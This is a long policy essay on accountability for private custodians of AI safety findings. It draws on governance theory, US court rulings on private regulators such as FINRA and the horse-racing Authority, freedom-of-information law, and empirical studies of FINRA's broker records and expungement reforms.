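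Organizations also judge one another, and those with a bad reputation among their peers struggle to get cooperation. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that a North Sea oil installation Shell wanted to sink held 5,000 tons of oil, but an independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's far lower estimate. Peer accountability of this kind would require a second qualified body to examine a custodian's evidence. Secrecy leaves few bodies able to do this, and they may share the custodian's clients. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation in closed networks of regulators can turn into collusion against outsiders unless the participants have different interests.

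Public reputational accountability applies most widely, and its penalty is a loss of prestige and support. It relies almost entirely on widely available information, so a custodian that ignored a warning would lose its reputation only if the public found out, perhaps through a leak or after a disaster.

Secrecy most weakens market, peer and reputational accountability, because these depend on many people knowing what happened. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability can still work if the relevant manager, supervisor, funder or judge learns the facts. So a body that has to keep secrets needs formal overseers more than an ordinary body does. A voluntary industry group has trouble meeting this need because its managers, supervisors and funders all come from the companies or depend on them.

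Grant and Keohane worry more about the loose accountability of non-governmental organizations as those organizations grow more powerful. A club for exchanging jailbreaks may need little formal oversight, but it would need more if a government began to rely on its advice before allowing model releases.

### Members, government and the public want different things

Adding overseers does not settle whose demands a custodian should meet. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, studies regulators that share their field with other bodies and often have no legal power of their own. A regulator without legal power needs people to accept it because it cannot order them to comply. Some people base that acceptance on legal rules and fair procedure, some on the regulator's goals, some on its expertise and effectiveness, and others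 on democratic representation.

These demands conflict over who sits on the board. Regulated firms often want a board of technical experts or their own representatives, while civil society wants a wider range of people. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, tries to balance the two by dividing its members into social, environmental and economic chambers. An AI custodian could copy this, but giving a consumer group a seat on a board that handles weapons-related findings would alarm the developers and probably the security services.

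Disclosure causes a similar conflict. Developers want a promise that the custodian will not pass on what they share. The government wants early access, possibly for purposes it does not want to explain. The public wants to know about dangers, including any that the government has decided to tolerate. Members may be less candid with a custodian that passes everything to the government, but a custodian that passes on nothing gives officials a reason to replace it.

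Black argues that one kind of accountability cannot simply replace another. A clean financial audit may satisfy people who worry about waste, but not those who wanted a say. Trying to satisfy everyone can also fail. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership, structure and procedures, partly in response to conflicting demands, and ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. Black calls this condition "multiple accountability disorder", a term borrowed from the political scientist Jonathan Koppell. Black reports in *Calling Regulators to Account* that a minority of scholars go further and hold that demands for accountability can stop an agency from doing its job or create a culture of blame.

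A statute could help by settling in advance whose demand prevails in the worst cases. It could require the custodian to tell a public authority about any imminent danger to life, whatever its members prefer, while protecting ordinary submissions from disclosure. A voluntary body would struggle to impose that rule itself, because members who dislike it can leave.

### Whether only elected governments may keep such secrets

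Suppose a custodian finds a serious danger in a widely used model and, for respectable reasons, tells no one outside the industry. Everyone who might be harmed is then running a risk they had no chance to refuse. A democrat can accept that some facts must stay secret and still insist that only a body answerable to voters may decide which ones. Voters can vote out a government that abuses this power, but they have no such control over a custodian, however wise or well-meaning its staff.

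Erman and Furendal support this objection in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, arguing that technology companies cannot decide on behalf of others because nobody has authorized them to. Even if companies faithfully passed on citizens' concerns, their authority would still come from the wrong source. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Buchanan and Keohane think that public discussion can correct the ills of too much openness, but that citizens have no democratic way to respond to what an unaccountable bureaucracy does in secret.

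Democracies already entrust important secrets to people nobody elected. Judges read sealed evidence, central banks know which commercial banks are in trouble, and auditors see confidential accounts. People accept this because each has a limited job and someone can review how it was done. Grant and Keohane describe judges as trustees, who should perform the duties of their office rather than simply do what those who appointed them want. They also note that if people had a right to participate in every decision that affects them, anyone affected by interest rates could demand a place in the Federal Reserve's discussions.

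Private bodies can acquire authority by delegation too. Erman and Furendal's example is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. They add that states usually delegate such authority to civil society organizations rather than companies, which matters when a proposed custodian is largely the industry's creation.

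States can also take power back. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) describes how professional accounting associations founded the International Accounting Standards Board. After more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, mounting criticism led to a new monitoring board under state control. Daugirdas expects governments to remain in charge of AI as well, and cites the Defense Department's decision in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had limited how its models could be used. The example supports her point about who has the power, but it also gives people a reason to want a custodian that the executive cannot pressure.

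The comparison with courts and central banks answers the claim that only elected bodies may keep such secrets, but it does much less to justify a custodian with a vague mandate and no reviewer. Judges usually have to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A central bank's mistakes tend to appear in the inflation figures, but a custodian's mistakes may never be detected. The government's power to abolish a custodian is not enough, because officials who do not know what it withheld have no reason to use that power. A custodian therefore needs review by people cleared to see the evidence, and that review must be closer than many of the bodies its defenders compare it with require.

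### Giving the public a way to object

Review by cleared insiders still leaves the public out. AI companies have tried to involve the public. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises disperse much power, because the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They want people to be able to challenge decisions that go against the public interest, which requires the ability to organize, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the body being challenged.

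The public can contest the rules for withholding findings even when it doesn't know what has been withheld. A custodian could publish draft criteria for what is too dangerous to disclose and answer objections from outside groups. A separate body should hear appeals about how the custodian applies those criteria. Researchers who can test released models themselves would provide independent information. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when there are many outside investigators, insiders cannot predict when someone will put scattered facts together. That might make a custodian's staff more reluctant to hide a flaw that outsiders could soon find.

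Independence from government does not by itself protect an unelected body from industry influence. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues for AI oversight that is independent of both companies and states, but admits that Meta chose many of the Board's first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The essay calls for appointments outside the company's control, more than one source of funding, and public reports on whether the company carried out the overseers' decisions.

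### Five questions for any custodian

1. Who appoints its leaders, and who can remove them? If the developers do both, the leaders answer to the developers. If a president can dismiss them at will, they may be no more willing than an agency to embarrass the president.
2. Who can inspect its files without its permission? The inspector should be able to pick the files and understand them.
3. Who can appeal against its decisions? A developer will usually find a way to contest an unfavorable opinion. It is more telling whether anyone can appeal when the custodian decides to do nothing, for example an employee or a cleared advocate for the public.
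4. What must it publish, and when? The minimum is its rules for withholding information, its sources of money, and figures on how many reports it received and what it did with them.
5. What happens if it fails? There should be a named penalty, someone with the power and the knowledge to impose it, and another body ready to take over the data. A government will hesitate to close the only custodian it has.

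## Court rulings on private bodies that hold public power

American judges have considered similar questions about private regulators since the 1930s. Their rulings show which checks they required before letting a private body use public power. But an arrangement can be lawful even when almost nobody is watching the private body.

### Coal prices and telephone subsidies

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry make rules for the rest. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement bound every company that had accepted the industry's code. Companies that refused the code paid a heavy tax. A shareholder sued to stop his company from accepting it, and in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck the law down. Justice George Sutherland called the arrangement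 "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". He reasoned that officials are presumably disinterested, but these rule-makers might have interests opposed to those of the competitors they were binding. The Court also thought Congress had no power over mine labor. It soon abandoned that view, but the objection to private lawmaking survived.

Congress then took the final decision away from coal producers. Local boards of producers still supplied expertise by proposing minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) point out that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission determined the prices.

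The private nondelegation doctrine comes from these cases. It allows a private body to exercise federal power only if the body is subordinate to a government agency.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who lack it. A private nonprofit corporation manages the fund and produces the financial projections that the FCC uses to set the payments. The Court found the corporation sufficiently subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and sets the rules it must follow. Anyone the corporation has wronged can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh, and its projections have no effect until the FCC has had a chance to revise them. The Court added that the corporation was "just doing arithmetic" and made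 no policy.

This test is easy to pass. According to the website Legis1's summary, the agency's approval is enough, however freely given. The Court checked who had formal authority rather than real authority, so an agency could pass even if it signed every recommendation without understanding any of them. The remark about arithmetic is less helpful to a custodian of AI safety data, because deciding whether a model gives real help with a weapon takes judgment.

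### Horse racing and the limits of later review

The fullest argument about how much control an agency needs over a private body concerns horse racing. In 2020, after several controversies in the sport, Congress put a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority. Five of the Authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

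The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found the first version of the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, wording borrowed from the law under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), a history of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

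The courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Sixth Circuit upheld them, most recently in December 2025, because the FTC controls the procedures and can review any penalty afresh. The Fifth Circuit struck them down in June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Duncan (2026), writing for the court, objects that review comes too late. By then the Authority may have searched someone's property, charged them and fined them, and the penalty applies immediately unless a judge or the FTC suspends it. If the accused settles, the FTC reviews nothing. The Authority can also sue for an injunction without involving the FTC.

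In one of Duncan's examples, the Authority's private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, although it conceded that he had bought the substance long before the ban and forgotten about it. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

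The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC could prevent abuses by writing stricter procedures. Duncan replies that Congress gave the enforcement powers to the Authority, and an agency cannot take them back by writing a rule.

Sauer and colleagues defend the law with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and penalizes the jockey. The FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself, so in practice the Authority has only made a recommendation. The argument is convincing when the evidence survives intact and the reviewer can understand it, as might be true of test results for an AI model. It is weaker for actions that later review cannot undo, such as a search of someone's barn.

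Neither theory deals with inaction. The FTC can review a penalty, but if the Authority decided not to investigate a well-connected stable, there would be no penalty to review. On Duncan's reading, the FTC could not overrule that decision either. The same gap would protect a custodian that withheld an alarming finding.

The FTC can review the Authority's penalties but rarely does. In 2024 Texas told the Supreme Court that the Authority had issued over 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken over 375 actions on doping and medication since July 2022. SCOTUSblog reported that FTC judges had reviewed penalties in just 13 cases, or about one for every 180 rulings and actions. This suggests that the FTC sees very little of how the Authority uses its powers. It doesn't prove that review is a sham, because many of the penalties were probably too small to be worth contesting.

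The Fifth Circuit has suspended its own ruling, so the law remains in force in the states that court covers, except Louisiana, which has separately barred it. In August 2026 the federal government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC, the Authority's supervisor, to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls.

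In the Fifth Circuit's opinion, Duncan gives FINRA's defenders some support by distinguishing FINRA from the Authority. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its regulatory role entirely, while the FTC can do none of this to the Authority. But Duncan expressly takes no position on whether the SEC's powers make FINRA constitutional.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

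Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, challenged FINRA's constitutionality in the courts in Washington. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found against Alpine, barred it permanently, and ordered it to cease and desist from the violations and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and filed its constitutional suit that October. In April 2023, with the internal appeal still undecided, FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. FINRA had concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

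Under FINRA's rules at the time, Alpine's expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it. On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that this was probably unconstitutional. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business and cannot revive it by winning later at the SEC. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, by the law firm WSHB, notes that the court did not halt the fast-track proceeding itself.

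The ruling was the first successful challenge to FINRA's enforcement power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). Judge Justin Walker wanted to go further and stop the whole proceeding. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that Walker thought FINRA's general approach to investigations and enforcement broadly violated the doctrine. The majority did not decide whether the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers apply to FINRA's staff.

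FINRA then amended its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect, which gave other firms the protection Alpine had won for itself. Alpine asked the Supreme Court for further relief, but the Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The Trump administration had opposed Alpine's request without defending FINRA's structure. It argued only that a dispute over a preliminary order was a poor case for deciding such large questions, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

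In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit against FINRA. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so its officers do not need presidential appointment. She also found it subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", noting that many of its actions have no legal effect without SEC approval. Alpine had complained that FINRA acts as both prosecutor and judge, but Howell ruled that this did not make FINRA part of the state for due process purposes. Only an appeals court could hear the claim that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

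The appeals court's reasoning ties the timing of review to whether anyone can reverse the decision. Applied to AI, it would protect a developer from being shut down by a private regulator before any official had looked at the case. Approval can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has released it for anyone to download. But the people at risk from a mistaken approval are not parties to the proceeding and may not know it took place, so they are unlikely to bring a case like Alpine's.

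A private regulator can also do damage before it imposes any penalty. *FINRA Under Fire* (Shumaker, 2026) describes an April 2026 lawsuit in which Boustead Securities and others allege that a public complaint from FINRA can cut off a firm's access to the market before the SEC is involved. If they are right, reviewing penalties in advance does not fully solve the problem. An AI evaluator that announced serious doubts about a model might similarly drive away customers without using any legal power.

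### The president's control over supervisors

The SEC was widely considered independent when the D.C. Circuit insisted on SEC review in 2024, but that independence is now doubtful. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the FTC without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president under threat of removal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's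 dismissal powers*).

The dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors, citing its "distinct historical tradition". The FTC decision directly covers only that agency, but the Congressional Research Service considers similar protections at dozens of others precarious.

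Before this ruling, someone who distrusted both industry and the White House could propose giving AI safety data to an independent commission. Now, if that commission could make binding rules or bring cases, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (April 2026), Mark Thomas proposes a supervised self-regulator for AI. Unlike critics of private custody, Thomas argues that independence now has to come from the private body's board, whose members the president cannot dismiss.

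The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far a private regulator can be protected from the president. The regulator needs an agency above it, and the president probably controls that agency, so a president could influence the regulator by having the agency reject its rules or budget. Thomas would let only the board remove its own members, but Duncan cited the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as one of the differences between FINRA and the horse-racing Authority. Protecting the board from the president therefore weakens the argument that the regulator is subordinate. A private board could still slow the president down, and a fight with it would at least be visible.

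Congress could also make a public agency less obedient by requiring Senate confirmation of its leaders, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act, a serious drawback in an emergency. These rules might suit a decision to withhold a finding from legislators better than a decision to warn the public.

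### The constitutional objection to a FINRA for AI

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free markets and limited government, objects to AI proposals based on FINRA because he thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The foundation thinks the debate over supervision misses this more basic problem. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) relies on the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their jobs. The president nominates the most important officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may allow a simpler process for "inferior" officers, but it has to say so. FINRA writes rules, examines brokers and enforces securities law, yet none of its officials have gone through either process. In a July court brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says the Constitution "forbids privatizing the presidency"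 and makes the same case against FINRA.

Supporters of an AI self-regulator reply that agency approval and review solve the problem. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, argues this in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Under his proposal, a private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action. A federal agency would approve or rewrite the binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. He reads the Alpine rulings as support for this division of labor. Thomas's plan also requires government approval of every rule, allows appeals to the supervisor and then to a federal court, and lets the supervisor enforce the rules directly.

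This is a good answer to the private nondelegation problem, but Morgan's objection is about who holds the job. Someone who accepts his premise could argue that a FINRA examiner uses federal power during an examination, whatever the SEC decides later. The defenders therefore also need the courts to keep treating such bodies as private. So far the courts have, with Howell doing so in FINRA's case and the Fifth Circuit in the Authority's, even though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers.

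Alpine argued that FINRA has too little government oversight if it is private, and that its structure violates the Appointments Clause if it is part of the government. Howell's ruling depends on FINRA being private but closely supervised. An AI regulator would find it harder to claim the same status if Congress created it by statute and let federal officials appoint most of its board. Those features would make it more accountable to elected officials, but they would also make it look more like a government agency.

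### Bodies that only hold data

Few of today's custodians come close to these limits. The private nondelegation doctrine applies when a private body exercises government power, for example by making binding rules or punishing people. Industry sharing bodies and independent evaluators do neither, even if officials rely heavily on the information they provide. The doctrine also concerns federal power, so a challenge to California's licensed verifiers would have to rely mainly on state law or the right to due process.

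If federal law required a private certificate before a model could be released, refusing the certificate would stop a company from selling its product, much as expulsion would have closed Alpine's business. Courts would then probably want an agency to be able to overrule the refusal. Where release needs no certificate, a custodian that stays silent imposes no penalty that anyone could challenge.

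Most of these cases began because someone with money at stake objected to being regulated, and the resulting checks mostly protect regulated companies and professionals. The lack of a successful lawsuit against a custodian is therefore poor evidence that it is accountable. Members of the public who want to know what a custodian has done with a warning need access to its records.

### Access to records

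The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from an agency of the executive branch, but it does not cover private organizations, even if they receive federal money or an agency has the right to inspect their files. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government was entitled to obtain the data from the private researchers but had never done so. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, so the doctors could not get them under the Act. The public would likewise be unable to get a custodian's files under the Act if a government supervisor could inspect them but took no copies.

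If the custodian does give copies to an agency, the Act applies to those copies, but an exemption for confidential commercial information may keep them secret. The leading case concerned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that gave safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission not release them without the Institute's consent. A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for the reports. Under the existing test, the government had to show that release would make such information harder to obtain or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit adopted an easier test for voluntarily supplied information, which stays secret if the supplier does not customarily release it to the public.

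The group had warned that an agency and an industry could agree to call a submission voluntary even where the agency had the power to demand it. The majority answered that nothing in the Act requires an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. A developer that hands over test results under a nonbinding agreement could probably rely on this ruling.

The Supreme Court extended the protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received through the food stamp program. The Court held that commercial information is confidential, without proof of substantial competitive harm, at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Three justices would have required some genuine harm to the business. A 2016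 amendment to the Act tells agencies to release records unless they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, and lower courts have differed over how much this requirement adds for commercial information.

Sending AI safety data to an agency would not necessarily let the public read it, but other officials could obtain it. The Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A congressional committee that knows to ask can also subpoena a private custodian.

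Courts have sometimes refused to treat a nominally private information holder as private. Federal law requires internet companies to report apparent child-abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house. The center must pass reports on to the police, and it may keep images that are illegal for almost anyone else to possess. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter flagged one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to the center, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four.

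The federal appeals court in Denver held that the center was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Neil Gorsuch, who later wrote *Argus Leader* as a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion and relied heavily on the special duties and powers that Congress had given the center. The defendant still lost because the courts found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

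A voluntary industry body has no such duties or powers, so *Ackerman* gives little reason to treat it as governmental. The argument would be stronger if Congress required every developer to report dangerous findings to one private clearing house and specially authorized it to hold them. The clearing house might then have to respect constitutional limits on searches when it opened a user's private conversations with a model. Its files could still be closed to the public, because the Freedom of Information Act defines "agency" in its own way.

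## FINRA: the record of a supervised self-regulator

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA's files, but FINRA publishes much of its information on individual stockbrokers. Outsiders have used those records to study the industry and to criticize FINRA. FINRA also helps run a huge database of stock and options trades that only regulators can search. The two databases let us compare how a private custodian fares when the public can see its data and when only regulators can.

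### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves under the new SEC. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to take the lead. "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door," he said, and he hoped never to need it. According to an essay on FINRA from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' rules and penalties, change the rules, and enforce the law directly. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

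FINRA oversees every brokerage that deals with the American public. That was more than 3,300 firms in 2022, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Membership is compulsory in practice, and the firms pay for FINRA through fees and fines. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on the board. SEC staff approve or reject its proposed rules, and a firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Since the Alpine litigation, fast-track expulsions also have to wait for SEC review.

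On paper this is a well-supervised body. Its main weakness is financial, because the firms it polices provide its income.

### What FINRA knows, and who can see it

FINRA runs the Central Registration Depository, a registry of brokers' jobs, qualifications, customer complaints, lawsuits and offenses. A firm or broker typically has 30 days to report how a complaint ended, and FINRA can punish those that don't. The SEC, state regulators, other self-regulators and brokerages use the registry to license brokers, choose targets for inspection and decide whom to hire, according to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*.

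The SEC therefore does not depend on FINRA's summaries of a broker's past. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, FINRA has less real authority because the SEC has a good chance of knowing the facts. The SEC is less likely to know what is in the files from FINRA's inspections of firms, since the public never sees them and the SEC reviews only some of the inspections.

FINRA publishes part of the registry on BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker. Many of the complaints there are unverified, since a customer's written complaint can appear before anyone independent has looked into it, and it may name the wrong broker. FINRA accepts this because complaints help predict later trouble, but publishing them unverified is hard on brokers who did nothing wrong.

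### What outsiders learned from BrokerCheck

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) measured misconduct across the whole industry using the BrokerCheck records of about 1.2 million brokers and advisers who worked between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries into 23 categories, some of which reflect only personal misfortunes such as bankruptcy. The economists counted six categories as misconduct, including criminal offenses, regulatory offenses and disputes that ended in the customer's favor.

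About 7% of advisers had misconduct on their records, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. The gap remained when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

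An outsider could not have produced these figures if the registry had been confidential. FINRA might have calculated them itself, but it would have had little reason to publish a ranking of the firms that fund it.

Publishing the records helped customers less. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties below the national averages for both income and college education than in other counties. Egan and colleagues suspect that some firms specialize in customers who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, but say the evidence is not conclusive. Disclosure helps only customers who look up the records, and an elderly investor choosing a broker may never have heard of BrokerCheck.

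### Brokers who had complaints erased

A broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's complaint from the broker's record. FINRA calls this expungement and allows it if the complaint is factually impossible or clearly erroneous, if the broker was not involved, or if the complaint is false. A court must then confirm the decision. FINRA deletes the entry from the registry as well as from BrokerCheck, so the SEC, state regulators and future employers can no longer see it either.

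Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, studied expunged records. FINRA publishes arbitration awards in a separate database, which still showed that a broker had requested expungement and whether the arbitrator had granted it. They searched the awards by computer, checked the results by hand and found 227 cases their search had missed by comparing the results with a list kept by investors' lawyers.

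They found 6,660 expungement requests filed from 2007 to 2016, equal to about 12% of the complaints that customers and firms had made. One broker had made 39 requests. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Someone opposed the request in 75% of the cases brokers lost but in only 28% of those they won. Most of the customers had already settled and had little reason to return to contest the broker's record.

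Brokers whose only earlier complaints had been expunged went on to commit misconduct more often than brokers with clean histories, which suggests that the erased complaints were not all baseless. The difference was 2.3 percentage points, when 0.70% of all brokers had new misconduct in an average year. Honigsberg and Jacob describe expunged brokers as 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend, but that seems to be an arithmetical slip. Adding 2.3 points to 0.70% gives 3.0%, or about 4.3 times the average.

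The arbitrators may still have been right. As Honigsberg and Jacob acknowledge, a complaint can be too weak to justify a permanent mark and still be some evidence about the broker. A fair process might therefore leave expunged brokers somewhat riskier than others, but Honigsberg and Jacob doubt that the gap would be this large or last for years.

They also tested whether winning an expungement makes a broker behave worse. FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides then strike out names. Among arbitrators with at least five decisions, some had approved every request and others none. A broker who drew a lenient list was more likely to win for reasons unrelated to the complaint, so comparing brokers who drew lenient lists with those who drew strict ones comes close to a randomized experiment.

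Brokers who won expungement in this way went on to have about 0.31 more years with alleged misconduct than those who lost, counting complaints that were later expunged. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms. One explanation is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, and an expungement resets the count of past offenses.

The evidence on misconduct is weaker than the headline result suggests. In a robustness check, the effect was statistically significant when Honigsberg and Jacob measured each list of arbitrators by its median member, but not when they used the average. Most of the increase in misconduct also came from further expungements, which some brokers may have sought because they had learned that requests succeed.

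The random lists were not public, so the test was possible only because FINRA shared them. FINRA deserves credit for helping with a study that was likely to embarrass it. But researchers who depend on a custodian's goodwill cannot count on getting the data next time.

### The expungement reforms

In October 2013, investors' lawyers reported that brokers were winning about nine in ten requests in settled cases. Two senators asked FINRA for an explanation that December, and Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed it again in 2019. The main reforms took effect on October 16, 2023, ten years after the lawyers' report.

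The expungement rules are strictest for "straight-in" requests, which a broker files against his own firm, so the customer is not a party. FINRA now picks three specially trained arbitrators at random, the parties cannot strike any of them, and all three must agree to grant the request. The broker generally has to file within two years of the end of the customer's case, or within three years of when the complaint was first reported if it never became a case. FINRA notifies state regulators, who may attend the hearing, and makes it easier for customers to take part.

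Rozen reports in *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms* that brokers filed 143 stand-alone expungement requests between the day the rules took effect and December 1, 2024, down from 681 in the same period a year earlier, although the earlier figures were inflated. By FINRA's own count, the number of cases filed then rose from 144 in 2024 to 313 in 2025.

The success rate also fell, but it has been rising again. The figures from before the reform come from a study by investors' lawyers that The DI Wire (2023) reported, and the later figures come from FINRA.

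| Straight-in requests decided | Granted | Total | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to August 2023 | 2,259 | 2,506 | 90% |
| 2024 | 38 | 62 | 61% |
| 2025 | 174 | 254 | 69% |
| January and February 2026 | 46 | 61 | 75% |

The two sources may count requests differently, and two months of data don't establish a trend. A high success rate could even be good news if brokers with weak cases have stopped applying. Edwards (2023), a law professor who had pushed for some of these changes, still objects that FINRA leaves the decisions to arbitration, where most requests had received little real scrutiny. He would prefer an administrative procedure. State regulators' right to attend may help if they have enough staff to use it.

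### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A trader can manipulate prices by placing orders on several exchanges, and a regulator who can see only one of them may miss it. The SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, which tracks quotes, orders and trades across the US stock and options markets. The 29 self-regulators govern the system together, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. The SEC and the self-regulators can search the data for regulatory purposes, but the public can't.

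The privacy objection concerns both hackers and the government. *Victory for liberty*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. Most of the people whose trades it records have done nothing to attract suspicion. Private management offers them little reassurance, since the SEC can still see the data.

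Brokers also complain about the cost. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, blames insular decision-making and large cost overruns on the way the self-regulators fund and govern the system. FINRA (2026) attributes much of the cost and complexity to the SEC's design rules and approval requirements. Both organizations have an interest in blaming someone else, but the SEC did order the system and approve its funding.

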